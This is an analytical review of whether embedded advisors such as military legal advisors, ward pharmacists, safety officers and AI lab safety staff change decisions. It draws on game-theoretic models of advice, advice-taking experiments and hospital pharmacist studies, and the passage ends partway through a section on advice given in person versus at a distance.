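# Do Embedded Advisors Change Decisions in High-Stakes Technical Organizations?

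## What an embedded advisor is and how to tell whether one mattered

An embedded advisor is a specialist who works inside an operational team and advises on its decisions but does not make them. Armies post lawyers to the headquarters that choose targets, hospitals send pharmacists on ward rounds, and AI companies employ people to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. The formal right to decide belongs to someone else, the decision-maker, who may be a commander, treating physician, program manager or lab executive. It is harder than it looks to find out whether, and under which conditions, an advisor's presence changes what the decision-maker does, because much of a good advisor's effect leaves no record and organizations credit their advisors with much that would have happened without them.

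Organizations appoint embedded advisors for several reasons besides improving decisions. *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, reports three reasons the safety researcher A. R. Hale gave in 1995 for managers handing safety work to a specialist: the specialist may know more than the manager, the specialist may only have more time, or the organization may doubt that managers will check themselves. Sometimes the law requires advisors. Article 82 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to make legal advisors available to military commanders when necessary, and the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty customary law as well (*Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, 2021).

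Advisors also offer legal protection. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, observes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021) that commanders would usually rather pause for a lawyer now than face prosecution later. More cynically, managers may want an advisor mainly as proof of compliance. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network, van Wassenhove and colleagues found in 2022 that regulation had pushed safety professionals towards that role. So an observer can learn little from the existence of the post about whether anyone means to listen to the advisor.

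### The roles and their neighbors

A military legal advisor tells commanders how the law of armed conflict applies to operations they are planning or running. A gender advisor gives guidance, training and technical support on gender equality, according to *Advancing Peace and Security* (George, Smith and Koppell, 2025). In a military headquarters, that includes pointing out how a plan will affect women and men differently. A clinical ethicist helps patients, families and hospital staff who are uncertain or in conflict about values in one patient's care, which is how the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities defines the work in the draft third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*.

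A ward pharmacist joins physicians on their rounds, checks the drugs they prescribe and suggests changes. A safety officer advises managers on hazards to workers or, in aviation and spaceflight, to the vehicle and the people aboard. AI lab safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities and advise executives on safeguards. They often work under a frontier safety framework, a lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides.

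Unlike all of these, an outside consultant leaves after answering the question in the contract. An embedded advisor stays and sees the whole run of decisions, including the ones nobody thought to ask about. Clinical ethicists are a borderline case, because many of them come only when somebody requests a consultation. An inspector comes from outside the team, checks its work against a rule, often after the fact, and reports to an authority that the team does not control. A gatekeeper decides whether a proposal may pass, as when an insurer's reviewer must approve a hospital stay before the insurer will pay for it. Some organizations also require an embedded advisor's signature, which makes the advisor partly a gatekeeper. Such a person is still an advisor because they help the team shape the plan before signing it.

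### Authority, placement and incentives

Three conditions could explain why one advisor changes decisions and another does not. One is authority, meaning what an advisor can do beyond speaking, and its levels can be roughly ranked. At the lowest level, the advisor can only speak, and a decision-maker who dislikes the advice can often ignore it without consequence. An escalation right lets the advisor take the disagreement to someone above the decision-maker, so the decision-maker may have to explain the choice to a superior. Sign-off means the action cannot go ahead without the advisor's approval, so the advisor can block it by doing nothing and the decision-maker has to do the persuading. Stop authority lets the advisor halt an action until someone more senior overrules the halt.

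The ladder is rough because sign-off applies once, when the signature is due, while an advisor can use stop authority at any time. A safety officer on a building site might well have the power to stop work but no right to approve it beforehand. An advisor's real power can also differ from their formal power. Dinstein, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes legal advisors as purely advisory, with the one notable exception of Israel, where in practice a lawyer's objection may amount to a veto. Conversely, a right of sign-off adds little to the right to speak if no advisor dares to withhold a signature.

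Placement covers where the advisor sits, which meetings the advisor attends, and when in the decision the advice arrives. It varies widely even within one role. The ICRC notes that some states appoint legal advisors at nearly every level of command, while others keep them in higher headquarters and military academies. Timing may matter as much as location, because a physician who is still choosing a drug can treat a pharmacist's suggestion as one option among several, but would have to admit a mistake to accept it an hour later.

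Incentives are what the advisor and the decision-maker each stand to gain or lose by disagreeing. The advisor's incentives depend mostly on the reporting line, meaning who directs, appraises, pays and can remove the advisor. *Organizational Reporting Structure* (Minnick, 2014) describes two common arrangements for safety professionals. Some work directly for the operations manager they advise and have a looser tie to a central safety department. Others belong to the safety department and have a looser tie to operations. Armies similarly choose whether a legal advisor answers only to the local commander or also takes overall direction from the defense ministry's lawyers.

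The Safety and Health Innovation Network, drawing on earlier research, says an advisor who reports to the line manager is close to the work but reluctant to challenge the boss, and at worst "captured", protecting the manager instead of the workers. An advisor who reports elsewhere can object more freely but may be absent when the decision is made. Decision-makers also have incentives. Dinstein argues that a commander who refuses a legal advisor's counsel and then commits a war crime can expect the refusal to count as an aggravating circumstance.

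### From being heard to preventing harm

Claims that an advisor mattered vary in strength. The weakest is that the team heard the advice. A stronger claim is that the decision-maker adopted it, and a still stronger one is that the decision differed from the counterfactual, meaning what the decision-maker would have decided without the advisor. The strongest is that harm fell. Researchers who study the same kind of service can test claims of quite different strength. For example, the outcomes in *Do we understand the intervention?*, a paper on how to evaluate clinical ethics support, range from the satisfaction of the people involved, through changes in the treatment plan, to deaths.

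Organizations can easily document that an advisor was heard, but they can just as easily stage it. An advisor can attend and speak at every meeting after the decision makers have already settled the question privately. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that for one person to influence another, the attempt must come before the response. In Dahl's example, a company president announces new policies and the top officials comply at once. The president seems to run the company, until an investigator discovers that the head of the sales department had first suggested every one of those policies to the president.

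The next rung can be measured by the acceptance rate, the share of an advisor's recommendations that the decision-maker adopts, which is easy to calculate from a log of recommendations. But people may adopt advice to do what they were going to do anyway, so the rate can overstate the advisor's influence. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. Every driver would comply, but that wouldn't show that Dahl had power over them. A policeman who directs drivers to turn does have power, because they would otherwise have gone straight ahead.

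Dahl defined the amount of power as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that a person does something when someone else intervenes and p2 is the probability that the person does it without the intervention. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance once the teacher threatens to fail anyone who has not read it, the teacher's M is 0.98. If the chance is the same either way, M is zero, even if the student reads the book. Dahl also warned that a researcher with incomplete records could mistake a senator who always guesses how the majority will vote, and votes that way, for the most influential member of the chamber, when the senator has no influence. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, an advisor who recommends only what the physician already intends will see every recommendation followed without influencing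 any decision.

A hypothetical hospital ward shows how much the acceptance rate can overstate an advisor's effect. Physicians write 100 drug orders, of which 20 are wrong. A later check in the central pharmacy would catch 12 of the 20, so without an advisor 8 wrong orders would reach patients. A pharmacist on the ward gets 18 of the 20 corrected, including all 12 that the later check would have caught. The physicians accept every recommendation, so the acceptance rate is 100%, and the log contains 18 corrected errors. But the number of wrong orders that reach patients falls only from 8 to 2, so the pharmacist has prevented 6 errors, a third of the number in the log. In Dahl's terms, the chance that somebody corrects a wrong order in time has risen from 12 in 20 to 18 in 20, so M is 0.3.

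Suppose a pharmacist on an identical ward raises only the 8 errors that the later check would miss, and the physicians accept 6 of the 8 recommendations.

| Ward | Recommendations | Acceptance rate | Wrong orders reaching patients | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | none | none | 8 | none |
| Pharmacist raises 18 errors | 18 | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Pharmacist raises 8 errors | 8 | 75% | 2 | 6 |

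A hospital that ranked its pharmacists by acceptance would reward the wrong thing, since both wards are equally safe. (Early corrections do save the central pharmacy some work, but the acceptance rate does not measure that either.)

A log can also understate an advisor's effect, because decision-makers who expect an objection may change their plans before the advisor speaks. This is an anticipation effect. Suppose physicians on the first ward write more carefully once they know that a pharmacist will read their orders, and so make 20 errors instead of 25. If the later check would still have caught 60% of the errors, 10 would have reached patients without the pharmacist, instead of 2. The pharmacist's true effect is therefore 8 prevented errors, but an analyst would compute only 6 from the orders physicians actually wrote, because the log leaves out the 5 errors they avoided.

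Effects of this kind can be large. Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2023) studied audits by Medicare, the US federal health insurance program mainly for older people. Every dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved the government $24–29, mostly because hospitals stopped providing some care rather than because Medicare reclaimed payments. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago puts the deterred share at 90 percent. Auditors are inspectors with money at stake, so the figure does not carry over to an embedded pharmacist or lawyer. Still, counting only the reclaimed payments would have missed nine tenths of the savings.

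A drop in harm is hard to attribute to an advisor. Minnick points out how difficult it is to count the incidents that one safety professional's efforts alone prevented, and where accidents are rare, a team may go years without one regardless of who is on staff. Comparisons between groups can also be confounded, meaning that some difference other than the advisor could explain the results. Organizations tend to send advisors where the danger is, so a simple comparison can make the advisors look harmful. In *Documented dietitian consultation in hospitalized underweight adults varies more by admitting diagnosis* (2026), a study of one hospital, patients whom a dietitian saw stayed a median of 12.8 days, compared with 7.7 for other patients. This gap could arise even if the dietitians delayed no one, because sicker patients may be more likely to get a consultation (indication bias) and patients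 who stay longer have more days on which one can happen (length bias). Confounding can also make advisors look more effective than they are, if careful organizations are more likely to hire them.

Comparing the same unit before and after the advisor arrives removes some of these differences but introduces others. The Institute of Medicine met this problem in *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989), its assessment of insurers who require approval for hospital stays. At Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, members under the traditional plan spent 680 days in hospital per 1,000 people in 1983. By 1985, members under the new review program spent 520, a drop of 24 percent. But members without the review had also dropped to 600, or 12 percent, as hospital use fell across the country. A before-and-after study would have credited the reviewers with the full 24 percent, twice the 12-point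 difference between the two groups. Even that difference is uncertain, because the review was optional and the customers who chose it may have differed from those who did not.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economists model advice by assuming what the advisor and decision-maker know and want, then working out when it is rational to give honest advice and when it is rational to ignore advice. These models can explain a pattern but don't establish how common it is. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher randomly chooses which participants receive advice, so the others show directly how people decide without it. But the tasks are artificial, and the advisor is usually a stranger whose career isn't at stake.

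A randomized hospital trial applies the same logic to real patients. If chance alone decides which wards get a pharmacist, the difference in errors between the wards includes both the mistakes the pharmacist pointed out and those physicians avoided because they expected the pharmacist to check. Such a trial can show that the pharmacist made a difference, but not whether authority, placement or incentives caused it, unless the researchers varied those too. Statistical comparisons of many organizations cover more settings and higher stakes, but confounding is always a concern.

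Interviews are the best way to learn about plans that people quietly dropped because they knew what the lawyer would say. They depend on memory, though, and witnesses may have reasons to make the advisor or themselves look good. Accident inquiries can often compel documents and testimony, so investigators can reconstruct who warned whom and when. But because inquiries follow accidents, they leave out the cases in which a warning prevented one.

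## Models and laboratory experiments on when advice is followed

Economists study how a rational listener interprets advice from a speaker who wants something slightly different. The standard model, known as the Crawford–Sobel model, comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An advisor knows a fact that matters to a decision and can send the decision-maker any message about it. The decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding.

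### How a difference in goals destroys information

In the usual version, the state of the world θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For example, θ could be the true danger of a planned launch, and the action a could be the amount of caution the program manager takes. The manager wants the caution to match the danger and has a loss of (a − θ)², so an error of 0.2 produces four times the loss of an error of 0.1. The safety advisor wants a little more caution at every level of danger and has a loss of (a − θ − b)², where b is the difference in goals, set here to 0.1.

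With no advice, the manager does best to choose 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. The loss would be zero if the advisor reported the exact danger and the manager believed it, but the advisor gains by exaggerating. An advisor who knows that the danger is 0.5 wants the manager to choose 0.6, and so reports 0.6. A manager who understands this subtracts 0.1 from every report, the advisor then adds 0.2, and soon the manager can't infer the danger from the reported number.

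A vague message can survive where a precise one can't. Suppose the advisor says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at some danger level c. On hearing "low", the manager picks the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "high", the manager picks the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The advisor will use the words honestly only if, at a danger of exactly c, both actions suit the advisor equally well. This means that the advisor's ideal, c + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

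c + 0.1 = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.3.

So the manager chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", which reduces the expected loss to 0.031, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) calculate in *Noisy talk*. An advisor who sees a danger of 0.29 would like the manager to choose 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the advisor has no reason to lie. A code with three messages would not work because each range has to be 4b (here 0.4) longer than the one below it, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1.

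The same arithmetic works for other differences in goals. The last column gives the manager's loss if the advisor made the decision instead, which is b².

| Difference in goals | Messages the manager can believe | Manager's expected loss with advice | Manager's expected loss if the advisor decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
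| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.083 | 0.063 |

At 0.25 or above, the advisor conveys no information. Crawford and Sobel proved under much more general conditions that advice of this kind always takes the form of ranges. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof and gives a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

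Organizations often appoint an embedded safety officer or lawyer because that person cares about something the team neglects. But the more the advisor's goals differ from the decision-maker's, the less reason the decision-maker has to believe the advice. The advice is also less precise when the danger is high. A report of "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so the manager sets caution at only 0.65 even when the danger is 0.95. A report of "low" covers a much narrower range, so the manager learns more when a cautious advisor reports low danger than when the same advisor reports high danger.

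The last column of the table shows that, with a difference of 0.1, the manager would lose only a third as much by letting the advisor decide as by asking for advice. Letting the advisor decide gives the manager a smaller loss at every level in the table, because the advisor's bias does less harm to the decision than the information lost when a biased advisor gives advice. The manager can't get the same benefit by promising to follow the advice, because a manager who has just heard the exact danger will be tempted to subtract the extra 0.1. The advisor's loss is also larger in the two-message arrangement, at 0.041, than the 0.01 it would be if the advisor were honest and the manager believed it. Both would gain from anything that made honesty credible, such as a professional license that the advisor could lose for lying.

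Cheap talk can also fail when the manager and advisor have identical goals. A manager who expects nothing useful from the advisor ignores every message, and an ignored advisor has no reason to choose words carefully. Economists call this babbling, and neither side can end it alone. It could easily happen in any organization that hires an advisor only as proof of compliance.

Real embedded advisors, though, have several advantages over the advisor in Sobel and Crawford's model. A pharmacist can point to a laboratory result and a lawyer to the text of a treaty, so the decision-maker can check the claim instead of trusting the person. Advisors who can escalate a disagreement or resign over it can back up their words with action. Embedded advisors can also hold conversations, while the advisor in the model sends only one message. Blume and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Krishna and Morgan that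 if both sides talk before the advisor reports, they can almost always reach an outcome that both prefer.

### Who decides when the decision-maker is busy

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker can only listen to advice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a boss who can also investigate, which takes time and effort. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody studies them. The boss has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss learns this, the boss picks the project he or she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. Otherwise the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much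 worse.

The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If the subordinate is informed 90% of the time and the boss 80% of the time, the subordinate in effect makes 18% of the decisions. If the boss is overloaded and informed only 20% of the time, that share rises to 72%, even though formal rights are unchanged. Urgency has the same effect, since a boss with little time makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve what they receive if they become involved only when the documents arrive. An embedded advisor who first sees a plan on the day of the decision is in much the same position.

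When a boss investigates more, the subordinate studies the projects less carefully, because the boss is more likely to overrule the result. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm does best by giving its bosses slightly too many people to supervise, since an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. A subordinate whose goals differ a lot from the boss's also has a reason to hold back information, because the boss could use it to overrule the subordinate. If the same holds for advisors, a commander who second-guesses every legal opinion will get fewer and less thorough opinions.

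Aghion and Tirole's model fits embedded advisors badly in one important respect. Its subordinate proposes the project, but an embedded advisor usually comments on a plan that other people have written. In a military headquarters or a program office, the planners most resemble the subordinate. So a busy commander hands real authority to the planners, and the advisor gets a share only if the commander asks for a second opinion or the planners can't go forward without one. Aghion and Tirole also treat doing nothing as safe, with a known value of zero. In intensive care, doing nothing may kill the patient, so objecting to a plan isn't a safe default.

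One way to measure real authority is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. Aghion and Tirole warn that this count must be corrected for self-censorship, because people don't propose what they know their boss will reject.

### Advisors who protect their reputation

Crawford and Sobel assume that the decision-maker knows exactly how the advisor's goals differ, but a commander who meets a new lawyer has to guess. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that this uncertainty can silence even an advisor whose goals match the decision-maker's.

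A hypothetical program manager thinks a new safety advisor is equally likely to be fair-minded, reporting what the evidence indicates, or a zealot who always says "stop". Each flight is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the advisor's evidence is right 75% of the time. After each decision, the manager learns whether the flight was dangerous and uses Bayes' rule to update their opinion of the advisor.

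| What the advisor says | What turns out to be true | Manager's belief that the advisor is fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Flight was safe | 100% |
| Go | Flight was dangerous | 100% |
| Stop | Flight was dangerous | 43% |
| Stop | Flight was safe | 20% |

A correct warning lowers the estimated probability that the advisor is fair-minded from 50% to 43%, since zealots give correct warnings too. A reassurance that turns out to be wrong raises it to 100%, because a zealot would never have given it. Even an advisor certain of the danger would protect their reputation by saying "go". In Morris's model, the fair-minded advisor wants a good reputation only so that the decision-maker will listen next time, when the advice may matter more.

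Honest advice breaks down completely, and the decision-maker learns nothing, when the present decision matters little enough compared with future ones. Morris points out that total breakdown is certain only in that case, which is reassuring for launches and airstrikes. But the same logic applies if the advisor wants a good reputation in order to win a promotion or a contract. An advisor whose career depends on the manager may have more at stake in the manager's opinion than in any one flight.

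Cutting the link between advice and reputation would also have drawbacks. Concern for reputation makes biased advisors moderate themselves and lets the decision-maker learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm that concern for reputation does, depending on the model's parameters. If an organization rotated its advisors so often that no manager knew their records, both fair-minded and biased advisors could speak freely. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that in some circumstances concern for reputation also leads unbiased experts to deliberately take the unpopular position so that they look good.

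The example assumes a manager who fears zealots. A manager who feared yes-men would think better of an advisor who objected, so a sincere advisor would be tempted to object too often. Morris also assumes that the advisor can't prove what the evidence was. When an advisor such as a lawyer or pharmacist can show the evidence, concern for reputation supports honesty instead of undermining it.

The assumption that the truth becomes known after each decision is harder to defend for this kind of work. When a manager cancels a flight, usually nobody learns whether it would have crashed. In the example, a warning that nobody can check lowers the advisor's standing to 33%, whether or not the warning was right.

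### Do people behave as the models predict?

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a simplified Crawford–Sobel game, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each pair, a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, while senders earned most when the choice exceeded it by a set amount, the difference in goals. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 players. No two players met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

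The table compares the correlations Cai and Wang observed with those that rational players would produce in the most informative outcome the theory allows. A correlation of 1 means that the receiver could infer the number exactly from the message, or that the receiver's choice tracked it perfectly.

| Difference in goals | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, observed | Number and choice, predicted | Number and choice, observed |
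|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The main prediction held up, as less information got through when the players' goals were further apart. But in every case except the first, senders were more truthful than the theory allows. Receivers also trusted them more than they should have. At a difference of 4, receivers earned an average of 65.8 points, but would have earned about 71.6 by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. Senders benefited, earning 36.9 points instead of 29.5. Players did not improve over 31 rounds. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game*, a reanalysis of the same experiment, found that receivers' choices were biased on average in every version, which can't happen if receivers correctly allow for the senders'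 motives.

In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) compared senders who could write whatever they liked with senders who could send only a number. The 74 participants were mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, and senders sent messages about a secret number between −100 and 100. The correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers. Minozzi and Woon had expected free text to bring behavior closer to the theory, but it moved behavior further away. Free text also raised earnings, mainly for senders, and most of all when the sender's and receiver's goals were so far apart that the theory predicts no communication.

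So the dilemma of the advisor with different goals is real but milder than the theory suggests, at least among strangers playing for about $20. This is partly because some people are honest even when lying would earn them more, and some believe what others tell them. A commander who has dealt with lawyers for twenty years may not be as trusting as a student.

### How much weight people give to advice

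Psychologists ask a simpler question: how far do people move towards advice when the advisor has no reason to mislead them? They usually use the judge-advisor design. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

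If a participant guesses that a bridge opened in 1900, learns that the advisor said 1940, and settles on 1912, the weight on the advice is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 that the participant adopted it completely. If participant and advisor are equally good at the task, a weight of 0.5 is best, because averaging two estimates cancels some of the errors in each.

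People usually move less than that. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger named the pattern egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), which reports experiments where people gave more weight to their own opinions than to the advisor's. They also found that people quickly form an opinion of how good an advisor is, and that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, quote the usual rule of thumb that people move about 30% of the way toward the advice.

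*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight people gave advice was 32% when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Of the sample and task characteristics examined, only this information about the advisor independently predicted the weight. Even a judge with good reason to think that the advisor knows more typically moves less than halfway toward the advice.

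An average weight of 0.37 on advice could mean that everyone moved about 37% of the way toward it, or that 37% of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a newer meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, examines these strategies. An organization needs a different remedy when a few managers always ignore an advisor than when every manager only partly follows the advice.

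In *Do We Listen to Advice Just Because We Paid for It?* (2008), Francesca Gino reported three experiments in which people gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to free advice of the same quality, apparently because they did not want to waste the money. If this holds, decision-makers might undervalue an embedded advisor paid from someone else's budget. But Harvard has since concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so this result should carry little weight until other researchers replicate it.

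Almost all of these studies used students or other members of the public. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, also included professional forecasters. They gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The result suggests that experience may make people harder to advise, although the advice came from an algorithm rather than a colleague.

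The judge-advisor design is especially useful because the judge writes down an answer before hearing the advice, which gives the researcher a direct record of what the judge would have decided without it. The experiments therefore show that people discount advice even when rank, rivalry and fear of blame cannot explain it.

Having to write down a first answer also limits how far the results apply. It may make people stick to that answer, so the experiments could understate the influence of an advisor who arrives before the decision-maker has formed a view. A single session also leaves out most of what could change over months of working together. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, describe learning as a neglected advantage of taking advice. A physician who learns from a pharmacist's corrections will make fewer errors in later orders.

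The weight of advice also doesn't translate into an acceptance rate, because estimates can move a little while many operational decisions are yes or no. Suppose a commander is 80% sure that a building is a legitimate target and will strike if the figure is above 50%. A lawyer puts it at 20%. If the commander moves 37% of the way toward the lawyer's estimate, the figure drops to 58%. With a highly regarded lawyer and a weight of 48%, it drops to 51%. Both figures are still above 50%, so the commander orders the strike in either case, despite taking the advice into account. A lawyer whose approval was required would have stopped the strike, but advisors in judge-advisor experiments can usually only give advice.

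### Assigned and sincere dissent

Objecting is often part of an embedded advisor's job, which makes the advisor a little like a devil's advocate, someone a group asks to argue against its preferred view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in two 2001 papers, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* and *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*. Groups discussed a problem while one member disagreed with the rest. In some groups that member really held the minority view, and in others the member was openly playing a role.

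Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more and better ideas than a devil's advocate did, even when the devil's advocate really held the assigned view and the group knew it. The researchers also found signs that a devil's advocate made people think up further arguments for the position they already had. A likely explanation is that people feel no need to reconsider when they know the objection would have come anyway.

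These experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions in small laboratory groups, so they are evidence that people engaged with the dissent, but not that they decided differently. The dissenters were also equals whose jobs did not require them to object regularly. An embedded advisor falls somewhere between a sincere dissenter and one assigned to dissent, since a lawyer may sincerely believe an objection that the commander takes as the sort of thing lawyers say. In Morris's model, an advisor who sometimes says "go" keeps the decision-maker's trust. Doing so might also make the advisor's objections harder to dismiss as part of the job.

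## Hospital pharmacists on ward rounds

Researchers have measured the effect of having pharmacists join ward rounds better than the effect of any other embedded advisor. Physicians on a busy ward write drug orders all day, a wrong order usually leaves a trace in the patient's record, and a hospital can put a pharmacist on one ward and not another. So researchers can often check whether patients came to less harm, as well as whether physicians took the advice.

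On a round, physicians and nurses review each patient on the ward and decide what to change in their treatment. A pharmacist who joins them has usually read the drug lists and laboratory results beforehand. *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit* (Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, 2010) gives examples of what such a pharmacist notices. One patient was getting an antiviral drug at nearly four times the right dose for their kidney function. Another had missed a day of their usual low-dose aspirin through an oversight.

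The alternative to joining ward rounds is to check orders from the central pharmacy. *Physicians' acceptance of pharmacists' interventions in daily hospital practice* describes how pharmacists there use software to review orders that physicians have already written, then contact the prescriber about any problem. In the Amsterdam hospital that Klopotowska and colleagues studied, the central pharmacists routinely checked only the injectable drugs prepared for the intensive care unit. They could not open the unit's electronic records, so they did not see patients' test results. They still caught gross errors, such as an anesthetic ordered at 35 milligrams an hour instead of 35 micrograms. A pharmacist on the round can also notice a dose that is normal for most people but wrong for a particular patient, and can say so while the physician is still deciding.

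### Fewer errors, and probably less harm

*Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (Leape, Cullen and colleagues, 1999) reports an early test that later researchers still use for comparison. A senior pharmacist joined the morning round in a medical intensive care unit in Boston, stayed on the unit for the rest of the morning and was on call for the rest of the day. The researchers read the records of randomly chosen patients, 75 from most groups, and counted preventable drug harms caused by ordering errors. They did the same in a coronary care unit with no pharmacist on its rounds. The table gives the harms per 1,000 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day).

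| Unit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, pharmacist joins the round | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Coronary care, no pharmacist on the round | 10.9 | 12.4 |

The physicians accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations about drug orders. The acceptance rate alone would not show what the pharmacist changed, but the researchers also used patients' records to count cases of harm. Because the study had a control unit, a hospital-wide improvement is an unlikely explanation for the results.

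PubMed labels the study a randomized controlled trial, but the researchers randomized only whose records they read. The pharmacist joined a single unit, which could have changed in other ways during the 14 months between the two measurements. The result may also depend on the individual pharmacist. Cullen told the newsletter that published *Outcomes-Pharmacist interventions reduce drug errors by 66%* (1999) that success depended on the pharmacist's personality and how well they communicated with physicians and nurses.

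Kucukarslan and colleagues (2003) ran the test in general medicine instead of intensive care. Preventable drug harms fell by 78%, from 26.5 to 5.7 per 1,000 hospital days, and physicians accepted 147 of 150 recommendations. AHRQ PSNet's *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events* (2008), a summary on a US government patient safety site, attributes the reduction to the pharmacist's involvement when physicians write their orders.

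The Amsterdam study tested a cheaper version. Two hospital pharmacists reviewed the orders of a 28-bed intensive care unit, on average three days a week for two and a half hours, and raised problems at the daily patient meeting. For three weeks beforehand, they had reviewed orders without the physicians knowing, except for one senior colleague who corrected the errors. Prescribing errors fell from 190.5 to 62.5 per 1,000 patient-days.

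In both periods the pharmacists counted errors in orders that physicians had already written, so the fall suggests that physicians were making fewer errors. Errors kept falling, from 77.8 in the first four months to 44.4 in the next four, while recommendations rose slightly when new trainee physicians arrived. That pattern fits learning, an anticipation effect or both. The evidence is limited because the baseline lasted only three weeks and the pharmacists who gave the advice also counted the errors.

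The evidence on harm was much weaker. Klopotowska and colleagues counted two harmful errors before the intervention and six over a much longer period after it. The rate fell from 4.0 to 1.0 per 1,000 patient-days, which they call significant in their conclusions, but chance could easily produce such a difference (P = 0.25).

Maaskant, Tio and colleagues (2018), in *Medication audit and feedback by a clinical pharmacist decrease medication errors*, used a stricter count of errors in the pediatric intensive care unit of the same medical center. Investigators searched the records of all included patients, and the experts who judged each suspected error did not know whose orders the pharmacist had reviewed. Errors fell from 2.27 to about 1.7 per 100 prescriptions, and the monthly trend improved significantly. Harmful errors fell from 23 to 6, but their monthly rate did not change significantly.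 The researchers had planned the study to detect a drop from 10 errors per 100 prescriptions to 3. The unit's error rate was already below 3 at the start, so the study was probably too small to show whether the pharmacist's work reduced harm.

Reviews of the wider literature are favorable but leave the same doubt. AHRQ PSNet's *Clinical pharmacists and inpatient medical care* (2011) summarizes a 2006 review by Kaboli and colleagues of 36 studies of pharmacists on rounds and other pharmacy services. More than half of the trials found fewer drug harms or errors, and none found a worse overall outcome. Maaskant and colleagues note that a later review by Cochrane, a network with strict standards for medical evidence, included only one high-quality study of a pharmacist on a children's ward. In that study, by Kaushal and colleagues, serious errors in a pediatric intensive care unit fell from 29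 to 6 per 1,000 patient-days after a full-time pharmacist arrived.

### Advice in person and from a distance

Published acceptance rates for hospital pharmacists' advice range from 52% to 100%. Placement seems to explain some of that spread, and four comparisons help show how much. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* (Obed-Arthur, Lim and Dunsmure, 2026) describes a Taiwanese study in which Yen and colleagues compared face-to-face and written advice in the same hospital. *Acceptance Factors for In-Hospital Pharmacist Interventions in Daily Practice* compares advice given on the wards of a French hospital with advice given from its pharmacy.

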